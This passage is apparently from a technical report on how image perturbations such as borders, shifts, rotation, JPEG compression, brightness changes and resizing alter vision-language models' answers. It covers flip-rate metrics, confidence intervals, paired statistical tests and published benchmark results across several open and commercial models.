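| Smaller photograph, no blank border | Shrink the file and send it alone | Surround the photograph with real scenery instead of a blank border |
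| Blank border, photograph at its original scale | Add the border and stay below the size limit | Paint the border over the photograph's outer edge |

For a model with a fixed input size, a shrunken file without a border doesn't work as a control, because the model's software enlarges it again. The tester can instead start with photographs of 1100 by 1100 pixels, using the central 1000 by 1000 as the clean image and the full photograph as the control. The central part then reaches the model at the same size and position as in the bordered copy, and the two files differ only in the outer 50 pixels on each side. Someone has to check that this strip doesn't change the right answer, for example by including another elephant.

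Painting the border over the edges of the picture keeps everything else in the same place and at the same scale, but a 50-pixel border hides 19% of a 1000-by-1000 photograph. This control therefore works only for pictures whose target is well inside the frame.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested pictures that they had shrunk and padded with black or white, as well as the shrunken pictures without padding. Using two colours helps because a black border might blend into a night sky and a white one into a page. If black changes many answers and grey changes few, the tester has found a problem specific to black borders.

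### Counting flips

Suppose there are N images with k variants each. Let a(i,0) be the model's answer for clean image i and a(i,v) its answer for variant v. The instance flip rate is the share of all variants with a changed answer:

instance flip rate = number of pairs (i, v) with a(i,v) ≠ a(i,0) / (N × k).

Image vulnerability is the share of images with at least one changed answer:

image vulnerability = number of images i with a(i,v) ≠ a(i,0) for some v / N.

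With only one variant per image, as in the invented test, both are 40/500 = 8%. To see how quickly image vulnerability can grow with more variants, suppose each variant independently flips the answer with probability p. The chance that one variant leaves it alone is then 1 − p, and the chance that all k do is (1 − p)^k. The expected vulnerability is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If flips are independent, a flip rate of 6.5% gives a vulnerability of 6.5% with one variant, 42% with eight and 84% with 27. If they are not independent, the vulnerability with eight variants could be as low as 6.5%, if the same images flipped on every variant, or as high as 52%, if no image flipped twice. Wani and colleagues measured 16.9%, which means that affected images flipped on about three of their eight variants on average (8 × 0.065 = 0.52 flips per image, divided by 0.169). To compare a test with 8 variants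 and one with 27, the tester should pick 8 variants from the larger test that are similar to those in the smaller one and recalculate the vulnerability.

A pooled flip rate also depends on the mix of variants. If a test has sixteen borders and two rotations, the pooled rate mostly reflects the borders. Reporting a separate rate for each transformation avoids this.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also calculated answer entropy, which measures how widely the answers for one image are spread:

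H = −Σ s(a) log s(a),

where s(a) is the share of the image's answers equal to a, counting the clean image, and the sum runs over the different answers. Entropy is zero if all the answers agree. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the clean image and to 26 of 27 variants. With natural logarithms, H is 0.15. If the answers split evenly between "yes" and "no", H is 0.69.

Entropy does not depend on which answer belongs to the clean image. If the model answers "no" to the clean image and "yes" to all 27 variants, H is again 0.15, although the flip rate for that image is 100% instead of 4%. Entropy is therefore useful for measuring how consistent a model is over a group of similar pictures, while the flip rate measures how often its answers differ from the one it gave for the clean image.

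### Margins and confident reversals

The margin shows how close an unchanged answer came to flipping:

margin = log p(chosen answer) − log p(runner-up).

If a border lowers a model's confidence in "yes" from 95% to 60%, the answer stays the same, but the margin falls from 2.94 to 0.41. Since the chosen answer always has the highest probability, the margin is never negative and can be equally large before and after a confident reversal. To follow the change, the tester should keep the clean answer fixed and calculate

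log p(clean answer) − log p(strongest other answer)

on each variant. This value turns negative when the answer flips. For the reversal from 95% "yes" to 95% "no", it goes from 2.94 to −2.94.

For a chosen confidence threshold, such as 95%, the confident reversal rate for one variant is

number of images with different answers, both above the threshold / number of images whose clean answer is above the threshold.

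The denominator leaves out images on which the model was unsure to begin with, because they could not show a confident reversal. Suppose the model in the invented test is at least 95% confident on 300 of the 500 clean photographs, and it never switches to a different answer with at least 95% confidence on the altered versions of those 300. The rate is then 0 out of 300.

### Accuracy and the no-image baseline

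A harmful flip turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse. If both rates use all N images as the denominator,

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy on the variant = harmful flip rate − helpful flip rate.

Suppose the model gets 400 of the 500 clean questions right, and of the 40 flips, 22 are harmful, 12 are helpful and 6 are from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls only 2 points, from 80% to 78%, even though 8% of the answers changed.

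A harmful flip rate also needs a stated denominator. Saxena and colleagues give two such rates for Qwen3-VL-8B under severe darkening, 4.4% and 4.0%. The two rates would differ by about this much if the first were a share of only the questions the model got right on clean images, which were 90.2% of the total, and the second were a share of all questions.

A small drop may also mean that the model didn't need the picture for many of the questions. To check this, the tester sends the same questions with no image. Saxena and colleagues call the difference between clean accuracy and no-image accuracy the visual gain, and they divide the accuracy drop by it:

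relative drop = accuracy drop / (clean accuracy − no-image accuracy).

If the model in the example gets 45% right without pictures, the pictures add 35 points to its score, and the 2 points lost to the border are about 6% of that gain. A loss of 100% would mean that the model does no better with the altered pictures than with none.

The relative drop is unstable when the gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 48.2 points from the pictures in MMBench but only 7.1 from those in MMMU-Pro. A one-point drop is therefore 2% of the gain on MMBench and 14% on MMMU-Pro, where one point is about five questions. No-image accuracy also depends on how the model responds to a missing picture. If the model refuses to answer and the tester counts refusals as wrong, no-image accuracy falls and the pictures seem more useful than they are.

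*PARC*, a framework for testing how sensitive vision-language models are to prompt changes, combines accuracy and certainty in one score: (2 × accuracy^m − 1) × certainty. The exponent m is set so that the score is zero when accuracy is at chance. With four answer options, m is 1/2, so a model with 81% accuracy and a certainty of 0.75 scores (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.6. A single score makes models easy to rank, but it can't replace separate figures for accuracy and certainty, because high accuracy with moderate certainty can give the same score as the reverse.

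### How precise the results are

The invented test found a flip rate of 8% on 500 photographs, and another 500 photographs of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For x flips among n images, with r = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[r + z²/(2n) ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For x = 40 and n = 500, this gives about 5.9% to 10.7%. Intervals calculated this way include the true rate in about 95% of such tests. The tester needs about four times as many photographs to halve the interval's width.

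Running the same photographs again does not reduce this uncertainty. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times on several tasks at temperature zero and found standard deviations below half a point. It warns against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, because the choice of test items adds much more uncertainty than variation between runs.

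Confident reversals could still occur in about 1% of images even if a test of 300 finds none. If the true rate is t, the chance of seeing none in 300 images is (1 − t)^300. This falls to 5% when t is about 1%, so rates above 1% are hard to reconcile with the result. The upper bound is roughly 3/n for n images, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 images without a single reversal. The bound applies only to this border and this kind of photograph.

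### Comparing answers on the same photographs

Because the clean and bordered sets show the same photographs, the tester should compare them image by image. Treating 80% and 78% as results from two unrelated groups of 500 gives a drop of 2 points with a 95% margin of error of about ±5. The paired calculation uses only the 22 harmful and 12 helpful flips, since the other images contribute nothing to the drop:

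standard error = √(22 + 12 − (22 − 12)²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.16 percentage points.

The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about ±2.3 points. That is less than half as wide, with no extra testing. The interval still includes zero, running from about −0.3 to 4.3 points, so the test doesn't establish that the border lowers accuracy, although the border clearly changes answers.

The same approach can show whether the border does more than shrink and move the photograph. Suppose the blank border changes 40 answers and the control with real scenery changes 28, with 20 images flipping under both. Then 20 images flip only with the blank border and 8 only with the scenery. If the two were equally disruptive, each image that flips under only one of them would be equally likely to be in either group. A split at least this uneven would then happen about 3.6% of the time, so the result is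 fairly good evidence that the blank border has an effect of its own. This is the exact version of McNemar's test.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. *M-GATE* used an equivalence test on paired items to test whether temperature zero gave about the same results as the default setting. In this test, the tester first decides the largest difference that would be harmless, then checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit in either direction. If the limit is 3 points, the border example fails the test, because the 90% interval for the drop runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. Five hundred photographs are too few to settle whether this border is harmful or harmless by that standard.

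### Why eight variants are not eight samples

Suppose the tester makes eight bordered copies of each photograph and again finds that 8% of answers change. The test now has 4,000 answers to altered pictures, but they come from only 500 photographs. If the target in one photograph is barely recognisable, the answers for several of its copies will probably change together, so a second changed answer for that photograph adds less information than one for a new photograph would.

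If ρ is the correlation between flips on variants of the same image, the variance of the flip rate is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

If images' individual flip rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for such data, the padding and cropping results from Wani and colleagues imply a correlation of roughly 0.5. With eight variants, the factor is then 4.5, and the 4,000 answers are equivalent to about 890 independent ones. The 95% interval for a flip rate of 8% is about 6.2% to 9.8%. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent would give an interval that is too narrow, 7.2% to 8.8%.

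Testers can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap. A program draws 500 photographs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all the variants of each photograph it draws. It calculates the flip rate, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the test asks several questions about each photograph, the program should keep those questions together as well.

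Testing many settings can also produce false positives. Even if none of the 31 variants in the grid affected accuracy, the tester should expect about one or two to appear significant at the 5% level by chance. The tester should therefore name the main comparison in advance, such as the 50-pixel black border against the scenery control, and confirm any other striking result on new photographs.

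## How often do padding, small shifts and rotation change the answer?

Most of the evidence comes from two studies that tested nearly the same set of small changes. In both, a border, crop or sideways shift of at most 16 pixels usually changed between 4% and 10% of a model's answers. The studies also show that a minority of pictures account for most of the changed answers.

Rosenfeld and colleagues took their questions from four collections: NaturalBench (7,600 questions), SeedBench (about 14,000), TextVQA (5,000 about writing in photographs) and DocVQA (5,000 about documents). They first shrank any picture larger than 1,024 pixels, then made 27 variants of each:

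- eight sideways shifts of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction, with the strip that left one edge reappearing at the other
- four black borders and four crops, of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels on every side
- one copy shrunk to 90%
- two copies shrunk to 90% and padded back to their original size, one with black and one with white
- two copies rotated by 30 degrees, one each way, in a frame enlarged to hold the whole picture
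- six copies with a short phrase printed in red near the centre

The table below gives the results for five open models on NaturalBench. In each cell, the first figure is the share of variants on which the answer changed, and the second is the share of images with at least one changed answer.

| Change | Variants | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
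| Border or crop | 8 | 7% / 17% | 8% / 21% | 4% / 11% | 5% / 13% | 5% / 14% |
| Sideways shift | 8 | 6% / 17% | 8% / 24% | 4% / 11% | 5% / 14% | 5% / 14% |
| Shrunk | 1 | 8% / 8% | 9% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| Shrunk and padded | 2 | 8% / 9% | 9% / 12% | 5% / 6% | 6% / 8% | 6% / 8% |
| Rotated | 2 | 8% / 17% | 14% / 30% | 7% / 14% | 16% / 27% | 12% / 21% |
| Printed phrase | 6 | 9% / 25% | 10% / 28% | 4% / 9% | 5% / 13% | 5% / 12% |
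| Any of these | 27 | 7% / 36% | 9% / 52% | 4% / 23% | 7% / 36% | 6% / 32% |

The second figures are hard to compare between rows because the rows have different numbers of variants.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only on the first 560 images. Borders and crops changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and affected 18% of images. For Gemini, the figures were 7% and 17%. With 560 images, the 95% interval around 18% is about 15% to 21%, which is too wide to distinguish either model from the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of the changes may also be run-to-run variation.

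Printed phrases changed 34% of GPT-4o's answers, far more than any other change did. On SeedBench they affected 58% of the images with questions about reading text, compared with 12% to 18% for every other type of question. This is partly because adding text to a picture makes a question about what is written there ambiguous.

### Most flips fall on the same pictures

Wani and colleagues applied similar changes to SeedBench pictures and tested Qwen3-VL-2B on four separate samples of 3,500. The standard deviation of the flip rates across samples was at most half a percentage point. In the table below, the percentages of answers and images are averages over the four samples, while the counts come from one set of about 3,500 pictures.

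| Change | Variants | Answers changed | Images affected | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border or crop | 8 | 6.5% | 16.9% | 725 | 642 | −0.3 |
| Sideways shift | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 694 | 618 | −0.3 |
| Shrunk, then re-enlarged | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 95 | 106 | +0.3 |
| Shrunk and padded | 2 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 232 | 181 | −0.7 |
| Rotated by 30° | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% | 390 | 262 | −1.8 |
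| Printed "Answer is ..." | up to 3 | 19.2% | 23.9% | 685 | 881 | +1.9 |
| Any of these | up to 24 | 7.9% | 37.6% | 2,821 | 2,690 | −0.2 |

Accuracy hardly moved under borders and crops because changes from wrong to right answers nearly offset changes from right to wrong. About a quarter of the changed answers went from one wrong option to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Rotation is the clearest exception among the geometric changes, with three changes from right to wrong for every two from wrong to right. The gain from printed phrases is a result of the study's design, because Wani and colleagues printed only options that the model had not chosen. A phrase could therefore name the right answer only when the model's original answer was wrong.

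Flips cluster on fragile pictures not only within borders and crops. The same pictures also tend to be fragile under different kinds of change. If the six kinds in the table affected pictures independently, one can multiply the shares of images that survived each:

1 − (0.831 × 0.832 × 0.921 × 0.900 × 0.834 × 0.761) ≈ 64%.

The observed share was 37.6%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench also gives 64%, while the observed share was 36%, although the model, questions and printed phrases were different.

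One likely reason is that fragile pictures are the ones on which the model had low confidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's confidence and whether its answer stayed the same under all the visual changes. When the model's top two answers score almost equally, almost any disturbance can flip the result, whether it is a 4-pixel crop or a slight blur. A short list of variants can therefore find many of the fragile pictures. In Wani and colleagues' test, borders and crops alone exposed 45% of the images that flipped under any change.

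The rates differ a lot between models, so finding out how stable a particular model is requires testing that model. For Gemma 3, Google's open model, borders and crops changed 10.2% of answers in the 4B version, affecting 24.9% of images, and 15.4% of answers in the 12B version, affecting 38.4% of images.

### How much of this is due to the border?

Both studies pool borders with crops, so neither gives a flip rate for borders alone. A pooled rate of 6.5% over four borders and four crops is unlikely to mean 13% for one type and 0% for the other, because sideways shifts, which neither shrink the picture nor remove any of it, changed almost exactly as many answers. Borders, crops and shifts all move the picture's contents across the patch grid, which may be enough to explain most of the flips.

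The copies that were shrunk and padded come closer to testing only the effect of a border. Shrinking a 1000-pixel-wide photograph to 900 pixels and adding 50 pixels of padding on each side leaves it covering 90% of the frame's width, compared with 91% if the same padding is added without shrinking. A model that resizes every image to a fixed size receives almost the same input either way.

Comparing these copies with the ones that were only shrunk roughly shows what the blank margin adds. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the first five models in the table below on NaturalBench, and Wani and colleagues tested the last three on SeedBench. Wani and colleagues enlarged the shrunken copies back to their original size, so those copies differ from the clean image only by a slight blur.

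| Model | Shrunk, no margin | Shrunk and padded |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2% | 5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2% | 6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11% | 18% |

The margin made no visible difference for the three Qwen models and raised the flip rate by 3 to 7 points for the other five. The way models fit a picture to their input may explain this. LLaVA-1.5 has a fixed input size, so it scales a shrunken file back up and receives nearly the same input as it would without the shrinking. Adding a margin makes the photograph itself smaller within that input and changes its position. Qwen2.5-VL keeps the file's own resolution, so shrinking alone changes its input greatly. A picture 1000 pixels wide becomes 36 cells across and one 900 pixels wide becomes 32, and every cell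 boundary falls in a new place.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. Wani and colleagues' re-enlarged copies were the same size as the originals, so the cell boundaries did not move, but Qwen3-VL-2B still changed 7.9% of its answers. For that model, a slight blur seems to change as many answers as adding a border.

The colour of the margin mattered less than its presence. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, well over half of the images whose answers changed with a black or a white margin did so with both. A plain border of about 5% of the picture's width changes an estimated 5% to 9% of answers in most of these models, and more in Gemma 3. Some of these changes come from the resampling involved in shrinking the photograph, so a border added without resizing it may change fewer answers.

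### Which questions are most fragile?

SeedBench sorts its questions into nine types. The table below shows the share of images in each type that flipped at least once.

| Type of question | Border or crop | Sideways shift | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 35% | 31% | 19% |
| Counting | 30% | 31% | 19% |
| Spatial relation between objects | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| Location of an object | 23% | 26% | 18% |
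| Attributes, such as colour | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| Identity of an object | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| Interaction between objects | 16% | 15% | 9% |
| Visual reasoning | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Scene as a whole | 14% | 14% | 9% |

Rotation looks less disruptive here partly because it had two variants per image instead of eight. On SeedBench, it also changed slightly fewer answers per variant, at 7% compared with 9% for borders and crops and 8% for shifts.

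Answers to reading and counting questions change most often, probably because they depend on fine detail and the competing answers are similar. A few pixels where one cup overlaps another can determine whether a picture shows four cups or five, but nearly everything in a picture helps distinguish a kitchen from a beach, so a small change can't remove the evidence. Answers to questions about position change less often than those for reading and counting, even though a new frame could alter the correct answer. This is evidence against the idea that most changed answers are legitimate responses to the new frame.

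Answers to questions about text in images also changed often outside SeedBench. Borders and crops changed 13% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on TextVQA, compared with 7% on NaturalBench. Some of that gap may come from scoring. TextVQA asks for a word or phrase instead of a choice between fixed options, so "Main St" and "Main Street" would count as different answers.

### Rotation

Rotating a 1000-by-1000-pixel photograph by 30 degrees without cutting off its corners requires a frame of 1366 by 1366 pixels, 46% of which is blank triangles. Resizing that frame to a model's fixed input size shrinks the photograph as much as adding a 183-pixel border on every side would. Some of the changed answers that Rosenfeld and colleagues attributed to rotation may therefore come from the smaller picture and the blank corners.

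Rotation was nonetheless the most disruptive change for four of their five open models. They suggest this is because most training pictures are upright. Rotation changed answers more often when the question involved reading. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it changed 13% of answers on DocVQA and 11% on TextVQA, but only 7% on SeedBench.

When a picture is rotated, a model should change its answer to some questions that depend on orientation. For example, a turtle sculpture that faces left will face right once the picture is upside down. Rotation should not change the answer to "Is the man wearing a gray suit?", yet when Rosenfeld and colleagues turned the NaturalBench pictures through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees, the answers to a considerable number of such orientation-independent questions also changed.

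Wani and colleagues concede that rotating or shifting a picture can alter the frame of reference for spatial questions. To check that this doesn't explain their results, they blurred 100 pictures from another collection, since blurring doesn't move anything in the picture, and 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers changed. The sample is small, but the result supports their view that a model's answer can change even when the right answer stays the same.

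Quarter turns avoid the blank triangles and the interpolation. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) turned pictures 90 degrees clockwise and tested three commercial models on three sets of questions about relations between objects. The table below shows accuracy before and after the turn.

| Question set | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 89% → 83% | 86% → 81% | 80% → 73% |
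| Reefknot, yes/no | 77% → 73% | 75% → 72% | 72% → 65% |
| R-Bench, yes/no | 80% → 79% | 76% → 49% | 80% → 73% |
| MMRel, yes/no | 90% → 59% | 91% → 53% | 64% → 30% |

These figures measure accuracy, but they also set a minimum for the number of flips. GPT-5.1 lost 31 points on MMRel, so it must have changed at least 31% of its answers there.

It is less clear how many of those changes were mistakes. Shin and colleagues kept the original answers as the correct ones, arguing that people mentally turn a picture upright before judging it. But if a lamp stands to the left of a sofa, a clockwise quarter turn puts it above the sofa. The correct answer to "Is the lamp to the left of the sofa?" is then still "yes" for the room, but "no" for the rotated picture. Claude may have been answering about the rotated picture when it scored 30% on MMRel, since a model that was just guessing on yes/no questions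 should score nearer 50%. It could also have started answering "no" to most questions in a set where "yes" is usually correct. Gemini's drop on R-Bench is harder to explain by rotation changing the correct answers, because GPT-5.1 lost less than two points on the same questions.

A quarter turn lowered the scores of four of the five open models that Shin and colleagues tested on R-Bench by between one and six points. The fifth, DeepSeek-Janus-7B, scored 64.66% on the upright pictures and after a quarter turn in either direction. This is probably not a good sign, because a model that gave the same answer to every question would also show no change.

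People can compensate for a turned picture because they notice the rotation, but models often don't notice it. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated 300 photographs by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked models to pick the angle. GPT-4o was right on 99% of upright pictures and 93% of upside-down ones, but on only 69% at 90 degrees and 19% at 270. On a subset of 50 photographs, people averaged above 97% at every angle, while GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably tell the two sideways positions apart.

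Shin and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.1 how a picture had been rotated barely improved its accuracy on Reefknot. But when they used a small program to detect the orientation and turn the picture upright first, accuracy returned to within half a point of its original level, so the model could answer the questions but couldn't correct for the rotation on its own.

Recognising an object seems much easier than working out how it has moved. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed six models an upright picture together with a copy turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. All six models picked the main object from seven options correctly every time on photographs and at least 94% of the time on sketches. The models could also see the upright picture, so the result doesn't show that they would have recognised the object from the turned copy alone.

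The models did worse when asked whether the second picture could be a rotation of the first. GPT-5.2 answered 99.5% of photograph pairs correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%, but Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to almost every pair and scored 50%, the same as guessing. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, with rotations of 10 to 90 degrees, even GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored only about 76%.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they shrank characters to between 10% and 90% of their size and filled the space around them with white. All the models still matched printed English letters about 99% of the time or better, but their accuracy on the 50 scripts was 74% to 83%. Matching two pictures is a different task from answering the same question twice, but the results suggest that a stability test made up of ordinary photographs will overstate how stable models are on diagrams, symbols and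 unfamiliar writing. Models can also be unstable on photographs. Saxena and colleagues found that mirroring pictures top to bottom was among the most harmful changes they tested on MMBench.

### Have the leading models of 2026 become more stable?

No published test appears to measure how often borders, small shifts or slight rotations change the answers of the leading commercial models of 2026. The closest is a brightness test by Jung and colleagues. They slightly changed the exposure of pictures from M3CoT, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, and measured how often the final answer changed.

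| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The two commercial models were far more stable than the two small open ones, but still unstable. They also differed from each other in stability by much more than their accuracy would suggest. Claude Opus 4.8 got 8.2% of the clean pictures wrong. If each question has one right answer and 21.7% of the model's answers changed, it must have got at least 13.5% of the altered copies wrong.

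Three of the four rates are well above the 4% to 10% typical of borders and shifts, and GPT-5.5's is near the top of that range. These rates don't show that exposure matters more than position, because M3CoT questions call for long written reasoning, which is more likely than a one-word answer to vary between runs on the identical file. Only a repeat-run flip rate for the same questions would show how much of the 9.6% or 21.7% comes from the exposure change. Jung and colleagues also tested small rotations, on medical images, but only for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

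## How much accuracy do compression, brightness change and resizing cost?

JPEG compression reduces recent open models' accuracy very little on multiple-choice questions about pictures. Severe darkening and shrinking reduce it more, though often less than a person would expect from looking at the altered picture. The broadest measurements come from Saxena and colleagues, who applied 49 kinds of change to pictures from two question sets. They tested 42 kinds at three strengths each and the other seven, such as mirroring, at one, for 133 settings in total.

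The March 2026 version of the study covers eleven open models. Nine answer directly with a letter: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2, and Gemma 3 12B. The other two reason at length first, and the figures below exclude them. On unaltered pictures, the nine models answered 85% to 91% of the 869 MMBench questions correctly, but 31% to 42% of the 532 MMMU-Pro questions. A later version, for the ICML 2026 conference, covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and gives the same main figures.

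### Compression and shrinking

The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy each family of models lost on MMBench under the strongest version of six changes.

| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Shrinking to 15% of width and height | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
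| Grainy noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Wavy distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Enlargement to six times the width and height | 28.6 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |

JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered each family's accuracy by less than a point, even though it leaves visible blocks in many photographs. At qualities 80 and 50, neither family lost more than 0.3 points. One likely reason is that JPEG discards fine detail first, and most MMBench questions don't depend on it. The training data probably also included many compressed photographs, since most photographs are stored as JPEGs.

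Shrinking a picture to 15% of its width and height removes almost 98% of its pixels, but accuracy falls by only 5 to 10 points because a few thousand pixels are often enough to tell a beach from a kitchen. The loss would probably be larger for small text or distant objects.

JPEG compression changed about 1% of answers from right to wrong for the two Molmo2 models and 4.3% for Gemma. Accuracy can't have fallen by more than these harmful flip rates. Gemma models also changed more answers than Qwen3-VL-2B when Wani and colleagues added borders, so their instability isn't specific to compression.

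At quality 20, the three Qwen3-VL models lost 0.3 points of accuracy, but at least 2.5% of their answers changed. They went from right to wrong on about 1.4% of questions, so they must have gone from wrong to right on about 1.1%. Borders and small shifts typically change more answers, between 4% and 10%, although those figures come from other questions. With so few changes among 869 questions, the margin of error for a single model's loss is about one point either way.

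On MMMU-Pro, strong shrinking lowered Gemma's score by 5.9 points and the scores of the three InternVL3.5 models by 4.6 to 6.5 points. These losses are smaller than on MMBench, but the pictures also added less to the average score, 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro compared with 46.7 on MMBench. A five-point loss would be about 42% of that gain on MMMU-Pro and 11% on MMBench.

### Brightness

Saxena and colleagues darkened pictures by multiplying pixel values by 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. On MMBench, the 0.7 and 0.3 settings raised the nine models' average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. At 0.1, a picture looks almost black, but its pixels can still take about 26 different values in each colour. A model receives those values directly, so it can use differences that a person would struggle to see on a screen.

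It is unclear how much the strongest darkening reduces accuracy because the published figures are inconsistent. Saxena and colleagues report a mean drop of 1.6 points in one place and a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL family in another. Even if Qwen3-VL is unusually sensitive to darkness, its average drop can't exceed its average harmful flip rate, which was 3.1% (2.7%, 4.0% and 2.5% for the three models). Either the 4.0-point figure is too high or the flip rates are too low.

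The two sets of harmful flip rates for Qwen3-VL-8B also differ. The darkening rates differ because they use different denominators, as described earlier, and so do the JPEG rates of 1.6% and 1.4%. After accounting for the denominators, differences of about three questions for enlargement and about five for wavy distortion remain unexplained, which are too small to affect the main findings.

The strongest brightening turns every pixel value of 102 or more into 255, but brightening was not among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine models on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, the strongest setting lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.5 points, or about 13 questions.

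Other tests found much larger effects. The small model that Ferdous tested named 22% of dishes correctly after severe darkening. In the test by Jung and colleagues, 10% to 62% of answers changed when the exposure changed slightly. Ferdous asked for a name without offering options, which is harder than multiple choice, where even a dim outline can help a model rule out three of four options. Jung and colleagues used questions that require long reasoning, which gives small differences more chances to grow. The small losses on MMBench therefore apply mainly to short answers chosen from a list.

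MMBench results are also a poor guide to medical images. A small shadow on an X-ray may differ from the surrounding tissue by only a few shades of grey, and a brightness change that merges those shades could remove the only evidence for the right answer. MMBench questions rarely depend on such small differences, so a hospital would need to test its own images.

### Do worse-looking pictures cause bigger losses?

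Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a change looks only weakly predicts how much it lowers accuracy. This is clearest across different kinds of change. Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass by swapping nearby pixels and blurring the result. Its mildest version lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points on average, far more than JPEG compression at quality 20 did.

Turning a picture into a colour negative lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, and mirroring the picture top to bottom lowered it by 10.3, although neither change destroys any detail. Some of that drop may come from correct replies being marked wrong, because Saxena and colleagues scored every reply against the original answer. A colour negative changes the right answer to a question about colour, and mirroring can change the right answer to one about position.

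Stronger versions of the same change usually did more harm. At the mildest strength, the MMBench score fell by one point or less in 304 of 378 combinations of model and change, compared with only 94 at the greatest strength. The average harmful flip rate rose from 1.8% at the mildest strength to 3.4% at the middle one and 6.3% at the greatest.

For 30% of the combinations of model and change on MMBench, and 56% on MMMU-Pro, a weaker version of the change lowered accuracy more than the next stronger one. Saxena and colleagues argue that this reflects the models' true behaviour because they altered the pictures the same way for every model. That removes one source of chance, but a different sample of questions would still give somewhat different drops in accuracy.

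If a change had no real effect at any strength, its three measured drops in accuracy would be in random order. Ignoring ties, they would increase with strength only one time in six, so five out of six harmless changes would count as exceptions. Many of the exceptions may be harmless changes like these, especially on MMMU-Pro, where the losses were smaller and there were fewer questions.

Chance is less likely to explain the results for glass blur, which reduced accuracy less as it became stronger. The Qwen3-VL models lost 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points at the three strengths, and the InternVL3.5 models lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. According to the list of settings, only the width of the blur changes with strength. A wider blur may smooth over the swapped pixels, so the version labelled mildest could have the most harmful artefacts.

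Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disturb the patches that the vision encoder reads. This is plausible, but accuracy alone can't show which part of a model failed. A method used in *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) could help locate the failure. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each stage of a model and compared the classifier's answers with the model's written answers.

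On clean photographs of dog breeds and bird species, a classifier using the output of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder was right 92% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 27% of the time. The encoder had kept the information needed to answer correctly, but the model failed to use it. Running the same comparison on blurred or shrunken pictures would show whether the encoder or a later stage loses the information.

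### Why did enlarging pictures do so much harm?

In the study by Saxena and colleagues, a change called "upsample" caused the largest losses. On MMBench, the nine models lost 2 to 5 points at a factor of 1.5, 12 to 19 points at a factor of 3 and 26 to 34 points at a factor of 6. This is surprising because enlarging a picture removes nothing from it.

Gemma 3's loss of 32.1 points on pictures enlarged six times is especially hard to explain. The model normally resizes every picture to the same fixed size, so an enlarged picture should shrink back to almost the same input as the original.

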